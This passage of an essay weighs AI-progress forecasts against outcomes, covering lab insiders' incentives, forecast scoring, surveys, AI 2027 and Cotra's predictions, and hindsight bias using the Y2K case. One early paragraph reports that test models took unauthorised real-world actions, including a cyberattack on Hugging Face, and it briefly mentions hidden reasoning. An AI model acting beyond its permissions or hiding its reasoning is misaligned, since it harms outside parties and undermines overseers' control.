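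Forecasts from inside AI laboratories may be exaggerated for several reasons. Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Safety researchers may gain influence if people think the danger is great, and someone who has lost an internal argument about a release may hope that publicity will reopen it. Calling a model too powerful to release can also be good advertising for the company that built it.

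Other incentives push employees to say less. Those who own shares could lose money if releases stopped, and those who leak could lose their jobs. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said that concern rose with seniority. If so, that deserves some weight, because senior people usually know more and have more to lose. But this is one person's impression, and senior staff have also had longer to absorb their colleagues' assumptions.

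The advertising explanation fits some of the claims better than others. Saying that a model is extraordinarily powerful might impress investors, but it is hard to see how a company benefits when its staff say that it can't control the model and that its executives may put profit before safety. Outsiders can also check some of the claims. The Riemann proof, which Alpöge produced with an unreleased version of Claude, supports the claim that the models are powerful. Fortune reports that models in internal tests at both companies had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. This supports the claim that the companies can't control their models, but not the further claim that nobody will find a solution.

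A reporter could probably find two dozen worried people at two large AI companies even if the models were fairly safe, so the number of sources alone should change a reader's view only a little. The specific claims about hidden reasoning should count for more, because they would be less likely to come up if nothing were wrong.

Actions a company takes at its own expense can be better evidence than its employees' statements. Suppose a company delays a model in 40% of cases where the danger is real and 10% of cases where it isn't. A delay is then four times as likely when the danger is real, which makes it as informative as the audit, even though the company usually doesn't delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. But OpenAI released the model on 3 September and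 initially limited its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, so the delay may not have cost much.

Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. The training delay is the stronger evidence because it had already happened, but outsiders would need to know how long it lasted to judge how large a sacrifice it was.

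Both companies could provide better evidence by using Kahneman's procedure. They could ask all their employees to write down, anonymously and before any discussion, the probability that the strongest model could be released safely, and then publish every answer. Contented employees would count as much as worried ones, and nobody would have to risk their job by talking to a reporter. However, the answers would still come only from people who had chosen to work there.

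## How AI forecasts compare with what happened

Anyone can check a dated prediction once the date has passed, whatever the forecaster's incentives. By December 2026, enough AI forecasts had reached their dates to compare those of AI researchers, superforecasters, the general public, company leaders and the AI Futures Project. Most of these groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but there were important exceptions.

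### How to score a forecast

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. If p is the probability that someone gave an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

(p − o)²

averaged over all the person's forecasts. Lower is better. Giving 90% to something that happens scores 0.01, while giving it 10% scores 0.81. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

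The table compares three invented forecasters on the same ten events, five of which happened.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% for all ten | Five of the ten happened | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% for five, 20% for the other five | Four of the first five happened, and one of the others | 0.16 |
| Cat | 100% for Ben's first five, 0% for the others | The same | 0.20 |

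Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, since half of the events Ann gave a 50% chance happened, as did 80% of the events Ben gave an 80% chance. But Ann's forecasts would be useless to anyone deciding which events to prepare for. Cat picked out the same events as Ben but scored worse because she claimed to be certain.

The simplest way to check a forecaster's ranges is coverage, the share of them that contain the answer. Carlini found many of his readers' ranges surprisingly narrow, which makes low coverage likely. But coverage is easy to game. A forecaster could get exactly 90% coverage by giving nine ranges from zero to infinity and a tenth that is bound to be wrong, even though these ranges give no useful information.

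Statisticians therefore also penalise wide ranges. A common score for 90% intervals, where lower is better, adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which it missed the answer. If a company's revenue turns out to be $30 billion, a range of $25–35 billion scores 10 and a range of $5–100 billion scores 95. A range of $10–20 billion scores 210, which is 10 for its width plus 200 for missing by $10 billion.

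### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked readers for forecasts about AI in 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the 421 responses. Respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected a lot from AI. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
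|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
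| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks, but the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast depended partly on when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Their median proved too low within weeks, and the accuracy of the overall median depended on people who answered after the announcement.

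The survey's revenue forecasts were the least accurate. Their starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that total revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so even with that starting figure they would have forecast at most about $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

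Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. These medians have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Three related questions are too few to say much about anyone's skill. Many people doubted, apparently correctly, that a model could invent a truly new threat. The weapons forecast was wrong because they overlooked the easier way to meet the standard, which was to give a beginner useful help.

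People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later made about equally accurate forecasts. Those who expected it later were very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance.

### What researchers expected of mathematics

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a December 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when an AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came 21 months after the survey.

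The wording matters a great deal with questions like this, as the table shows.

| Forecasters | What had to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median about 2054 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially assists | 60% chance by 2040 |
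| 17 forecasters on Metaculus | AI solves one independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median December 2035 |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets the panel's condition, because Claude certainly gave substantial assistance. It doesn't meet the condition in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), because Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months. The Navier–Stokes proof can meet the Metaculus condition only once a journal has published it. A forecaster could therefore have predicted far too late a date for one of these questions while another is still unresolved.

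Small changes to a question can also change the forecast. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives an example from the first survey in this series, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. They gave 2020 as the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of recognising a new kind of object, but they also put the chance of AI doing this by 2026 at 50%. Two ways of asking about human-level AI produced medians of 2061 and 2138. Grace and colleagues found the same kind of gap in 2023.

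Even the median requires some interpretation. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher gives only three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. Analysts must then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and there are several defensible ways to do both.

The date of 2054 could therefore have been rather different. But the wording probably doesn't explain the whole error, because people who answered quite different questions also underestimated the pace of progress. The expert panel gave AI only a 10% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, gave 7% by the end of that year.

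Alexander suggests another explanation, based on Platt's Law, an old joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Thirty years is far enough off that nobody will ask how it will happen, but near enough to sound hopeful. If researchers choose dates partly for how they sound, their forecasts will tend to move later. Between 2016 and 2022, the date they gave for a typical milestone moved three years later, half as far as it would have if they had always placed the milestone the same number of years away. The 2024 forecast for mathematics was exactly 30 years away.

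### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold standard in 2025 with 35 points out of 42, as AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records. Both forecasts scored poorly on the Brier scale, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, with 0.83 for the experts and 0.96 for the superforecasters.

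The institute now regularly surveys a larger panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time. That forecast can't be checked until 2030, but an early result suggests it may be too low. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

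The panel's forecasts of capabilities went out of date faster. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best model at the time could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

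Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and that experts did somewhat better. This ranking may not last. In the spring survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2037. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had, possibly because they learned faster from being wrong.

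Experts on the panel forecast that 23% of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported this widely discussed result as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* shows the corrected wording. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance.

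### How *AI 2027* has held up

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* made unusually specific predictions, so the project could grade them. In early 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that speed, an event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take about 37 months.

OpenAI's valuation shows how such a grade works. It was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. The increase took six months instead of two, a third of the predicted speed. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

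The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, partly because seven of them were about computing power, where the scenario did well. METR's time horizon could also score either 104%, compared with what the project's model had predicted, or 66%, compared with the graph the project originally published, which contained an error.

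By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to Lifland and colleagues. They had also removed some old predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores that AI had reached late, so the change in questions may explain part of the rise. The AI Futures Project's largest error was expecting far more Americans to name AI as a major problem than did, which the AI Digest's readers had also expected. The scenario's predictions about China had also largely failed, since Beijing had not merged the country's AI projects into one.

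AI's contribution to the speed of research has moved the most relative to the scenario. In early 2026 it was one of the measures furthest behind. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that it was five months ahead, which helped to move their own forecasts to 2027. Such a large change in nine months probably means that the measure is hard to estimate as well as fast-moving.

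*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most things that its authors could measure in 2025, but it was still closer to what happened than most surveys were. It would be odd to call it either an underestimate or hype.

### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra made several forecasts in January 2026, including one of METR's time horizon. She also chose ten tasks and gave AI an 80% chance of being able to do each of five by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each of the other five. In August she scored the forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

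| | Task with an 80% chance | Status on 13 August | Task with a 20% chance | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player after 50 hours | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
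| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure, or an excellent story game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

If Cotra was well calibrated, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, four from the first group and one from the second. By mid-August it had completed between two and four, depending on how strictly the results are judged. The count alone doesn't show that she was too cautious. She reached that conclusion mainly because of how early AI completed some of the tasks, and estimated that it was reaching them 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

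The mathematics paper was hard to score. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by then, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided. She decided that AI had met the prediction in spirit, because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics. She also had a lot of help with the scoring from two AI models, Fable and Sol, which sometimes gave different answers about whether AI had done a task.

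Every step of organizing a birthday party looks easy for a current model, from the invitations to the cake, but Cotra couldn't find a case of AI doing the whole thing. A wedding is harder because an agent would have to deal with caterers, photographers and relatives for months, and one serious lapse of judgement could ruin the day.

### What company leaders predicted

Todd thinks company leaders are the main group who were too optimistic, and only slightly. If they say something will happen in six months, he suggests expecting it in six to 18 months.

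The record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger. By August 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions about AI, and only the one about an olympiad medal had come true. It marked four as wrong: Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon be writing 90% of code, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

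These two verdicts are compatible, because AI Forecast Ledger records whether something happened by the stated date, while Todd considers how late it was. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* concludes that Amodei was probably wrong, but that the true share of AI-written code may have been quite high. In 2026, many software teams did reach about the level he predicted, so his prediction seems to have come true months late, at least for those teams. A company that had dismissed it as advertising would have been less well prepared than one that had applied Todd's rule.

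AI Forecast Ledger also deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, and people tend to publicize their boldest ones. Five of these predictions can't establish anyone's general accuracy. Todd's examples, however, may make forecasters look more accurate than they are. He praises Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who foresaw the progress in mathematics in July 2025, when Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". But when many executives make predictions, some will be right by chance.

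Todd's rule is also harder to use over longer periods, because it allows so much time that it can hardly fail. Multiplying Hinton's five-year prediction by three gives 15 years, which would leave it open until about 2031. Amodei has also written that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, according to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*. Stretching the rule to cover this gives a date between now and the early 2030s, which is roughly what many people without inside knowledge would say.

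### Whether almost everyone underestimated AI

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI holds up well for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's figures, the two companies had passed $100 billion in July.

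Other forecasts were too high. The AI Digest's readers overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and greatly overestimated public concern about AI. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

Most forecasters were roughly right about the economy. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of it would probably continue as normal for a while. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Someone who foresaw the progress in mathematics, which was harder to predict, and concluded that the economy would be transformed by 2026 would have been wrong about the economy, which is what mattered to most people. Patel has said that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.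 Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, apart from the revenue figures.

This pattern may partly arise because forecasters need questions with clear answers, which favours the kind of task that AI is best at. Cotra acknowledges that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI. People might have overestimated AI on tasks involving birthday parties, office politics or badly explained customer requests, but those forecasts would have been very hard to score.

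Many of the errors also had the same cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd says he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Anyone who did the same would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and task length. Those three misses are closer to one mistake than to three separate ones, since the same forecasts would all have been too high if progress had slowed down.

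Todd's other mistake was to extend low benchmark scores in a straight line. If a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a straight line predicts 6% after another six months, but if the score is doubling, it will be 8%. Two and a half years after the 2% score, the straight line gives 12% and doubling gives 64%. Scores can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%, but a straight-line forecast from the bottom of a benchmark will usually be too low. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

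### Why a good record can go bad

The 2016 survey of researchers shows why a short record shouldn't be trusted. When Alexander checked its 32 milestones in 2023, the researchers' forecasts looked very accurate. They had been too early on six and too late on six, and only one answer had fallen outside their 90% intervals. The exception was the video game *Angry Birds*, at which they had thought AI would almost certainly beat people by then.

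In 2022 a new group of researchers, chosen in the same way, answered the same questions. This time AI reached nine milestones earlier than predicted and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% intervals. ChatGPT reached five of them three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. The researchers also predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019.

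Anyone who trusted the second survey because the first had done well would have been badly misled. The first survey's success also looks less impressive now. It predicted that AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2066. In 2023 nobody could count this as a mistake because AI hadn't yet proved such theorems, so a check that early was bound to miss the largest errors among forecasts that put milestones too late.

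The same problem affects any attempt to use the past two years to predict 2035. Someone who expected a milestone in nine years might conclude from Cotra's results that AI is moving about 40% faster than expected. If that pace lasts, the nine years shrink to about six and a half, and the date moves from 2035 to 2033. If 2026 was a single jump worth a few months of progress, the date hardly changes. Cotra didn't automatically raise her estimates for the most extreme developments when the earlier tasks came sooner than expected.

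The past two years are weaker evidence about who is right about 2035 if both sides expected what happened. Some people with long timelines expected benchmark scores to rise quickly but think the scores are a poor guide to real work, so high scores do little to undermine their view. Epoch AI names Ege Erdil as an example. Patel reports that Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040 in late November 2026, although he had seen the same events as Kokotajlo.

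Questions on which people now disagree will better distinguish accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs. The second question is probably the better test, because people have argued for years about what counts as a great discovery, while most workers will know whether AI can do their job.

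## When a response counts as an overreaction

Whether a forecast comes true doesn't show by itself whether people overreacted to it. Suppose engineers estimate a 30% chance that a dam will fail overnight, the mayor evacuates the town below, and the dam holds. The evacuation proved unnecessary, but it was hardly excessive at those odds. If the mayor had ordered the evacuation because of a dream, it would have been excessive even if the dam had burst.

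A response can also start out proportionate and become excessive. If the engineers inspected the dam at dawn and found it sound, keeping everyone away for another month would be an overreaction.

### Which response to judge

People have responded to AI in very different ways, and the same evidence can justify one response but not another. For example, a data centre with a 10% chance of earning back 20 times its cost, and a 90% chance of earning nothing, may be a good bet for a rich investor even though it will probably fail, but it would be reckless for a pension fund to put all its money there.

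Legislators mostly impose burdens on other people. A rule that delays each new model by two weeks for testing needs much weaker evidence than a ban that could keep useful systems out of hospitals for years. A law that expires after two years also needs less evidence than a permanent one.

Safety research is cheap compared with building AI models, so even a small chance of preventing a disaster may justify it. The research could still be excessive if the researchers would have done more good working on malaria, and it could do harm if a company concluded from a weak test that a dangerous model was safe.

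A student who gives up a place at medical school because AI might replace doctors by 2032 bears most of the loss herself. A 10% chance of that happening would hardly justify her decision, but it would easily justify a government spending a few million dollars on a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. Even if she is right about what AI will be able to do, her decision could still be a mistake, because hospitals may keep hiring doctors long after AI can do most of their work.

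Alarm is a belief rather than an action, so it needs a different test. Someone who gives a disaster a 90% chance when the evidence supports 10% is too alarmed, even if they do nothing about it.

### A good precaution usually looks wasted

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a $20 million loss that otherwise has a 10% chance of happening. Its expected benefit is $2 million, twice its cost. Yet there is a 90% chance that the loss would not have happened anyway, in which case the precaution looks like a waste. Someone who takes ten such precautions against unrelated dangers has about a 35% chance of never needing any of them, and would then probably have a reputation for worrying too much, even though all ten decisions were good.

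The precaution breaks even when the chance of the loss is 5%, because 5% of 20 is 1. At 3% the expected benefit is only 0.6, so taking the precaution would be an overreaction.

Real precautions often work only partly, and some cause harm of their own. If p is the chance of the loss, L its size, e the share of it that the precaution prevents, c the precaution's cost and h the harm it causes, the precaution is worth taking when

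p × e × L > c + h

The table applies this to the same example, with a 10% chance of losing 20.

| Precaution costing 1 unit | Expected benefit | Cost plus harm | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works fully and does no harm | 2 | 1 | 5% |
| Prevents half the loss | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Works fully but causes harm of 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| Prevents half the loss and causes harm of 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 15% |

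The last precaution is excessive at 10%, although the danger is as likely and as serious as before. People who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree about pausing development, if some of them think less careful companies would ignore the pause and catch up.

A precaution can also be excessive because a cheaper one would have done nearly as well. Suppose an alternative costs 0.2 and prevents three quarters of the loss. Its expected benefit is 1.5, so its net gain is 1.3, compared with 1 for the full precaution. The full precaution is still better than doing nothing, but it costs 0.8 more than the alternative and adds only 0.5 in expected benefit.

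These sums treat a loss of 20 as exactly 20 times as bad as a loss of 1. If the larger loss would ruin someone, they should be willing to pay more to avoid it than the sums suggest.

### How knowing the outcome distorts the probability

To judge the precaution fairly, someone looking back has to recover the 10%, which is hard once they know what happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports some of the first experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was.

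Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event. The events were the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta, and two cases from psychotherapy. Each had four possible outcomes. Some students were not told how the event ended, while others read a final sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the true result. Fischhoff assigned these endings at random, so most of them were false. He then asked all the students how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

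Students who did not know the result of the war gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Students who had read that the Gurkas won gave the Gurkas a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result. Across all the events, naming an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. The detail that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats seemed more relevant to students who thought the British had won.

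Fischhoff acknowledges that learning from an outcome isn't always a mistake. A Gurka victory might teach someone that mountain warfare favours the defenders. So in a second experiment he told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The average increase was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked them to guess the answers of students who hadn't been told the outcome, and the increase was 8.7 points.

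People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and lower for the rest.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work, with 890 participants, and two failures. The general effect doesn't depend on that one paper, because Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that later studies found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct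 what they knew at the time might reduce it.

If AI causes no disaster by 2035, many people will probably remember the warnings of 2026 as less plausible than they seemed at the time. After a disaster, people would find the same warnings obvious and wonder why anyone hesitated.

### How knowing the outcome distorts the verdict

People judge a decision partly by its result, even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor decided to operate.

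The students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and at −0.05 when the man died. Near the end of the study the researchers asked eight students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

A later experiment with money is more relevant to precautions. Students judged a man who could take $200 or accept an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. Taking the $200 resembles a precaution because he gives up a likely gain to avoid a risk. Students rated this choice lower when it turned out to be unnecessary, giving it 9.3 on a scale from −30 to 30 when the gamble would have won and 15.1 when it would have lost.

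The bias also affects whom people trust. In the last experiment, students read about another student who made two choices between decks of cards and whose success depended on luck. They were generally more willing to let that student choose for them after two wins and less willing after two losses. In one version, the losing student had made the better decisions. A forecaster who was lucky about AI in 2026 might gain followers in the same way.

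In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The outcome's effect was larger than in the original study, at about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, and it appeared even among people who said outcomes shouldn't count.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, however. Baron and Hershey point out that if a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. If an AI company keeps its safety evidence secret, outsiders will have to judge a release partly by what happened next, and the company can't fairly call that bias.

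### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is a good test because people made a huge effort to prepare for it and then little went wrong on the day. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Faults in a payroll program are routine, but Thomas (2017) explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that this one could be a common point of failure for a huge number of systems. People feared that power, water and banking would fail together.

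*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites an estimate that the United States spent about $100 billion preparing. Worldwide estimates ran from $320 billion to $500 billion. The faults that appeared were mostly minor. Some credit card companies billed customers twice, Medicare payments were late, emergency phone lines had problems in several places, and a spy satellite worked less well for a time, but none of these caused serious disruption.

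Some faults never became public, but a long blackout would have been hard to hide. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international centre, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. The committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, attributed this to embarrassment, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

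The Senate committee judged the spending necessary, but the economist John Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted. He said much the same in newspaper columns in 1998 and 1999, so hindsight can't explain his view. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) argues that outside a few critical systems, organisations should have used "fix on failure", waiting for a program to go wrong and then repairing it.

His main evidence comes from countries and firms that did little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and a British business group told travellers to avoid the country for five weeks around New Year. Nothing serious happened in Italy, in Eastern Europe, or at the many small firms that had not prepared.

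The committee admitted it was surprised by how well other countries had done. It suggested that they had made many repairs in the last two months of 1999, using tools and lessons from the countries that started early. Multinational companies had fixed their own systems abroad, and some operators had switched to manual control or set their clocks back. Quiggin replies that if copying others at the last minute worked, Australia should have done it too, instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars. His reply is strong for any one country but weaker for the world as a whole, because if every country had waited, there would have been nobody to copy.

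The evidence about the Y2K bug also changed before the deadline. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machines to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. The consultancy Gartner had expected about 35% of all failures to occur during 1999, when many organisations were already processing dates in 2000. Quiggin notes that nobody reported a critical failure in 1999 and concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

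That goes slightly too far. If the true expected number of critical failures had been two in 1999 and four in 2000, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of seeing none in 1999 would still have been about 14%. But the absence of critical failures in 1999 was strong evidence against dozens of them, and so against spending much more on systems that could safely fail for a day.

Whether a response counts as an overreaction also depends on the system involved. In the comments on Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years afterwards, a software engineer recalls finding faults that would have affected a company that tested samples for millions of patients in Queensland. Samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so the laboratories couldn't wait for a repair. Another programmer remembers filling in a compliance report for a calculator program that never used the date. Quiggin had sat on the board of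 a public body with no critical systems, where the recommended precautions included checking the microwave ovens, but he accepts that repairs to critical systems were worthwhile.

The early work on banks, hospitals and power grids therefore seems proportionate, while much of the blanket checking was excessive, especially by late 1999. Quiggin blames the excess on lopsided incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing happened and might face a lawsuit if something did, while one who overspent could say the spending had worked. AI companies face a different imbalance. A company that delays a model loses customers straight away, but the harm it prevents would mostly have fallen on other people.

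### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can affect whether the event it predicts happens. If hospitals improve their defences in response to a forecast of a terrible cyberattack, the attack may never happen, and the forecaster may look foolish even though the warning helped prevent it. Forecasts of AI progress have the same problem when they assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Warnings can also bring the danger closer, for example if investors hear that AGI is near and speed up its arrival by funding its development.

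A forecaster who was wrong can also claim that nothing happened because people listened, so the claim needs checking. Suppose one forecaster gives the attack a 60% chance if hospitals don't prepare and 10% if they do. A sceptic gives it 5% either way, and a listener initially thinks the two are equally likely to be right. If the hospitals prepare and no attack comes, the listener should still give the first forecaster a 49% chance of being right. The listener learns almost nothing in this case because both had thought an attack unlikely if hospitals prepared. If the hospitals don't prepare and no attack comes, the figure falls to 30%.

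The most useful evidence on whether a response was an overreaction comes from places that ignored the warning, which is why Italy matters so much in the argument about Y2K. AI may not allow such a clean comparison, because if one dangerous model could cause harm everywhere, precautions that developers take in other countries could also protect a country without AI rules.

### What to write down now

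Since warnings about hindsight don't work and people misremember their own forecasts, later judges will need records from the time. Y2K left a few good ones. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* describes advice in which the Australian Treasury said it was puzzled that Germany and Japan had been rated as high risk. It thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence. The government therefore had a calmer view available before the date, so critics aren't relying only on hindsight. But Quiggin found no serious attempt to compare the costs and benefits afterwards, and Australia's official account of the programme was 17 pages long.

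A government that passes an AI law could publish how likely it thinks the danger is with and without the law. It could also list the cheaper options it rejected, publish the objections of officials who disagreed, and name the evidence that would lead it to relax the rules. In 1999, a commitment like that last one might have cut Y2K spending as soon as the new figures for chips came in.

Companies could deposit their secret evidence with an archive that would publish it after five or ten years. The evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment would be a good candidate, because by 2031 it would be of little use to competitors but would still show how strong the case for rapid progress was.

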